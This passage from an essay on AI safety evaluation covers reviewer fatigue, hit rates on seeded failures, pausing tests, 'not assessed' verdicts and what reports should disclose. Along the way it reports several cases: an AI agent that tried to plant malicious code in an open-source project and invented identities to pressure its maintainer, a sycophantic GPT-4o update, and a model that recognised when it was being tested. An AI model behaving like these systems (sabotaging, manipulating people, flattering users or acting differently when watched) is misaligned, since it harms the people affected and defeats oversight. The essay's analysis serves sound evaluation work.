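A team whose true hit rate has fallen to 75% would still reach 80% on 200 seeds about 6% of the time, while a team at 90% would almost never score below 80%. The limit on false alarms is necessary because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. The most dangerous kinds of failure also need their own minimum hit rates. A team that catches 162 of 180 seeded password thefts but only 4 of 20 seeded acts of sabotage still has an overall hit rate of 83%.

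Workload limits in medical laboratories are a possible model for the backlog rule. In August, New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed standards that would require each laboratory to set a limit for every person who screens slides. The limit could be no higher than 80 gynecologic slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours, which allows six minutes per slide. The laboratory would have to reduce the limit in proportion for a shorter day, so people couldn't get through a full day's quota in a morning.

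If each reviewer is capped at 225 transcripts a day, five reviewers can read 3,375 in three days. If more than that are waiting, the team has to add reviewers, extend the deadline or drop some tests from its claim. The cap stops reviewers from speeding up as the deadline approaches, but 225 a day may already be too fast.

### Stopping the clock

The UK's AI Security Institute stopped some of its tests in the summer of 2026 for security reasons, not because of fatigue. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. An AI agent working on a cyber challenge had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

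The AI Security Institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and said that before resuming them it would restrict internet access, monitor runs as they happened and rethink the design of its tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that the institute had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work.

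An evaluation team can copy both parts of this response. People who noticed a problem could stop the work at once, without first proving how serious it was. Because the institute had published its conditions for restarting, it couldn't quietly lower them when the pause became inconvenient. For an evaluation team, the conditions for restarting after a fatigue alarm might be two nights of normal sleep and a passing score on a fresh set of seeds.

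The incident also shows how a rule can go out of date. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A hit rate measured on last year's failures can become outdated in the same way. The team should review its rules before each new model arrives, and never while waiting for a result.

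Pausing an evaluation must also extend its deadline by the length of the pause. Otherwise, evaluators who report a problem on Wednesday will have to do three days' work in two, and they will soon learn not to report problems.

### When someone thinks something is off

Test results can look good even when expert testers are uneasy about a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, automated tests mostly looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

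None of the testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking future launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good.

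The OpenAI case is weaker evidence for trusting hunches than it may seem, because companies rarely publish accounts of launches that went well despite a tester's doubts. Outsiders therefore don't know how often such doubts are false alarms. If every vague worry could block a release, few models would be released. A written objection could instead delay the release by one day, while a rested colleague turns the worry into specific prompts and runs them. The person who approves the release would then answer the objection in writing. At OpenAI, a day of asking the model to judge bad plans and foolish ideas might well have revealed the problem.

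Tired evaluators may be less likely to object, or may find it harder to say what bothers them. OpenAI's account doesn't discuss the testers' working conditions, so it can't show whether this happened there. A team can make objecting easier by accepting a one-sentence objection and asking for the details the next morning.

### Keeping the sound part of the work

When a day's hit rate falls below the minimum, the team should set aside only that day's judgments of "harmless", because only those have become unreliable. A failure that a tired reviewer found and a colleague confirmed still counts.

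If the team can't reread Friday's 2,000 transcripts in time, it can make a claim about only the other 8,000, with the limit scaled down from 50 failures to 40. If those 8,000 contain 48 failures, rested reviewers will find about 43. Correcting for the ones they miss gives an estimate of 48, which is over the limit, so the model still fails. The team reports Friday's failures separately, since the developer has to fix them regardless.

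Removing Friday's transcripts works only if they were a random share of the total. If reviewers left all the sabotage tests until Friday, removing that day would remove sabotage from the evaluation, and the team would have to report that it hadn't assessed sabotage.

### "Not assessed" as a third outcome

A team that can give only two verdicts has to guess when it has done too little work. Financial auditors have a third option. The PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a US auditing standard, says that limits on an audit's scope, such as the timing of the work or missing evidence, may require auditors to qualify their opinion or give none. Their report should then explain why.

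Apollo Research made a similar choice when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for the model includes a statement that Apollo co-wrote. Apollo received early versions of the model on January 24 and 26, 2026. It found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, so Apollo doubted that it could learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. It stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

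Apollo had preliminary results that could have sounded reassuring, but it kept readers from treating them as a pass. The statement does not mention fatigue. But the release was on February 5, only 12 days after Apollo first got access, and miclchen reports that Apollo's testing window was even shorter. Both periods are well below the 20 business days that the European code calls appropriate.

The AI Security Institute reached a different kind of conclusion about the same model after three working days. It found no cases in which the model sabotaged safety research, but it listed the limits of that finding. It had tested few scenarios and only one kind of risk, and sabotage might be extremely rare or occur only when the model was confident it wouldn't be caught. When shown two conversations, the model could also tell which one was a test 80% of the time. After a short evaluation, evaluators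 can therefore make a narrow claim and state its limits, or make no claim if the missing work would leave readers with a false impression.

Recording *not assessed* is useless if everyone then proceeds as if the model had passed. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes the fact that Apollo's missing verdict was "treated as a non-event". This is partly unfair, since Anthropic reported the missing verdict under a separate heading and said it wanted further testing. But it still released the model within two weeks of Apollo's first access. The evaluation team and the developer should agree beforehand on what a missing verdict will lead to, such as a delay, a smaller release or stricter safeguards in the unassessed area.

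A "not assessed" label also needs a reason next to it, because evaluators may not have been given access to the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that the AI Security Institute would not get access to new models from either company. The reason might be "the developer gave no access" or "our hit rate fell to 70%". Without it, a developer that expects a bad result could withhold access and get the same label as one whose testers ran out of time.

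### The cost of waiting

Each of these rules can delay a release, which also does harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has 60 failures per 10,000 transcripts and an 80% chance that it is safely under the limit. The bad model would pass about 95% of the time on a strained reviewer's uncorrected count and about 7% of the time on a rested reviewer's count. The overall chance of a wrong pass is therefore about 19% with the strained reviewer and 1.4% with the rested one. Waiting for the rested reviewer is worthwhile if a wrong pass would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay.

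If the chance of a bad model is 2%, waiting is worthwhile only if a wrong pass would do nearly 60 times as much harm as the delay. The case for waiting is therefore weak for a small update in a low-risk area and strong for a new model that might help someone build a weapon. People will disagree about how large these harms are, and a company that loses money every day it waits shouldn't be the only one to estimate them.

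Releasing a model on incomplete evidence can sometimes be reasonable, because the evidence is never complete and waiting leaves users with the old model, which may be less safe than the new one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that releasing that model was correct even though the company's decision process was breaking down. A team can make a good decision after a weak evaluation, but that is no reason to expect its next decision to be good.

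Holding a model back also protects people less if other models offer the same abilities. When OpenAI paused some development of its Astra model in August 2026, most experts quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* welcomed the decision. But Nick Mo, who runs a security company, objected that attackers were already using open-weight models with similar capabilities, and that restricting legitimate customers only made defense harder. His argument is strongest when the abilities really are comparable, which evaluators have to test.

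Whether the developer can undo the release probably matters most. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, which stopped the problem from continuing, though some users may have been harmed in the meantime. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, or take back instructions for a weapon. An incomplete evaluation may be enough for a limited release that the developer monitors and can reverse, but it is a poor basis for a permanent one.

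A developer that releases a model without a verdict should say publicly that the outside evaluation was incomplete and explain why it released the model anyway. Readers can then disagree with the decision. If the developer instead asks exhausted evaluators to call the result a pass, readers won't know that it made that decision.

Rules can also change between evaluations. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Companies may have good reasons to revise these commitments, but readers can judge a verdict only if they know which rules applied when testing began.

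### What a report should disclose

Readers of an evaluation report usually learn much more about the model than about the people who judged it. A page on the evaluators' conditions would let them decide how much weight the verdict can bear. Like the red-team log, it should give totals for the team and not for each person. It should state:

- how many evaluators worked on each stage, what relevant experience they had, and who employed them
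- when they got access to the model, when they had to finish, and how many hours they spent reading, attacking the model and setting up tests
- what share of the reading, the red-teaming and the final decision came from people who met the team's definition of rested
- the longest shift, the longest reading session and the most days anyone worked in a row
- how many transcripts people read in full, read in part or left to an AI grader, and how long they spent on each
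- the number and origin of the seeded failures, and the hit rate for each kind of failure, with its interval
- the number of confirmed failures before and after correction for misses
- how much of the work a second person checked, and whether that person could see the first judgment
- every alarm and pause, what caused it, and what the team did with the affected work
- the rules the team set before testing, and any it changed afterward
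- any objections from evaluators, with the answers they received
- every area the team did not assess, and why
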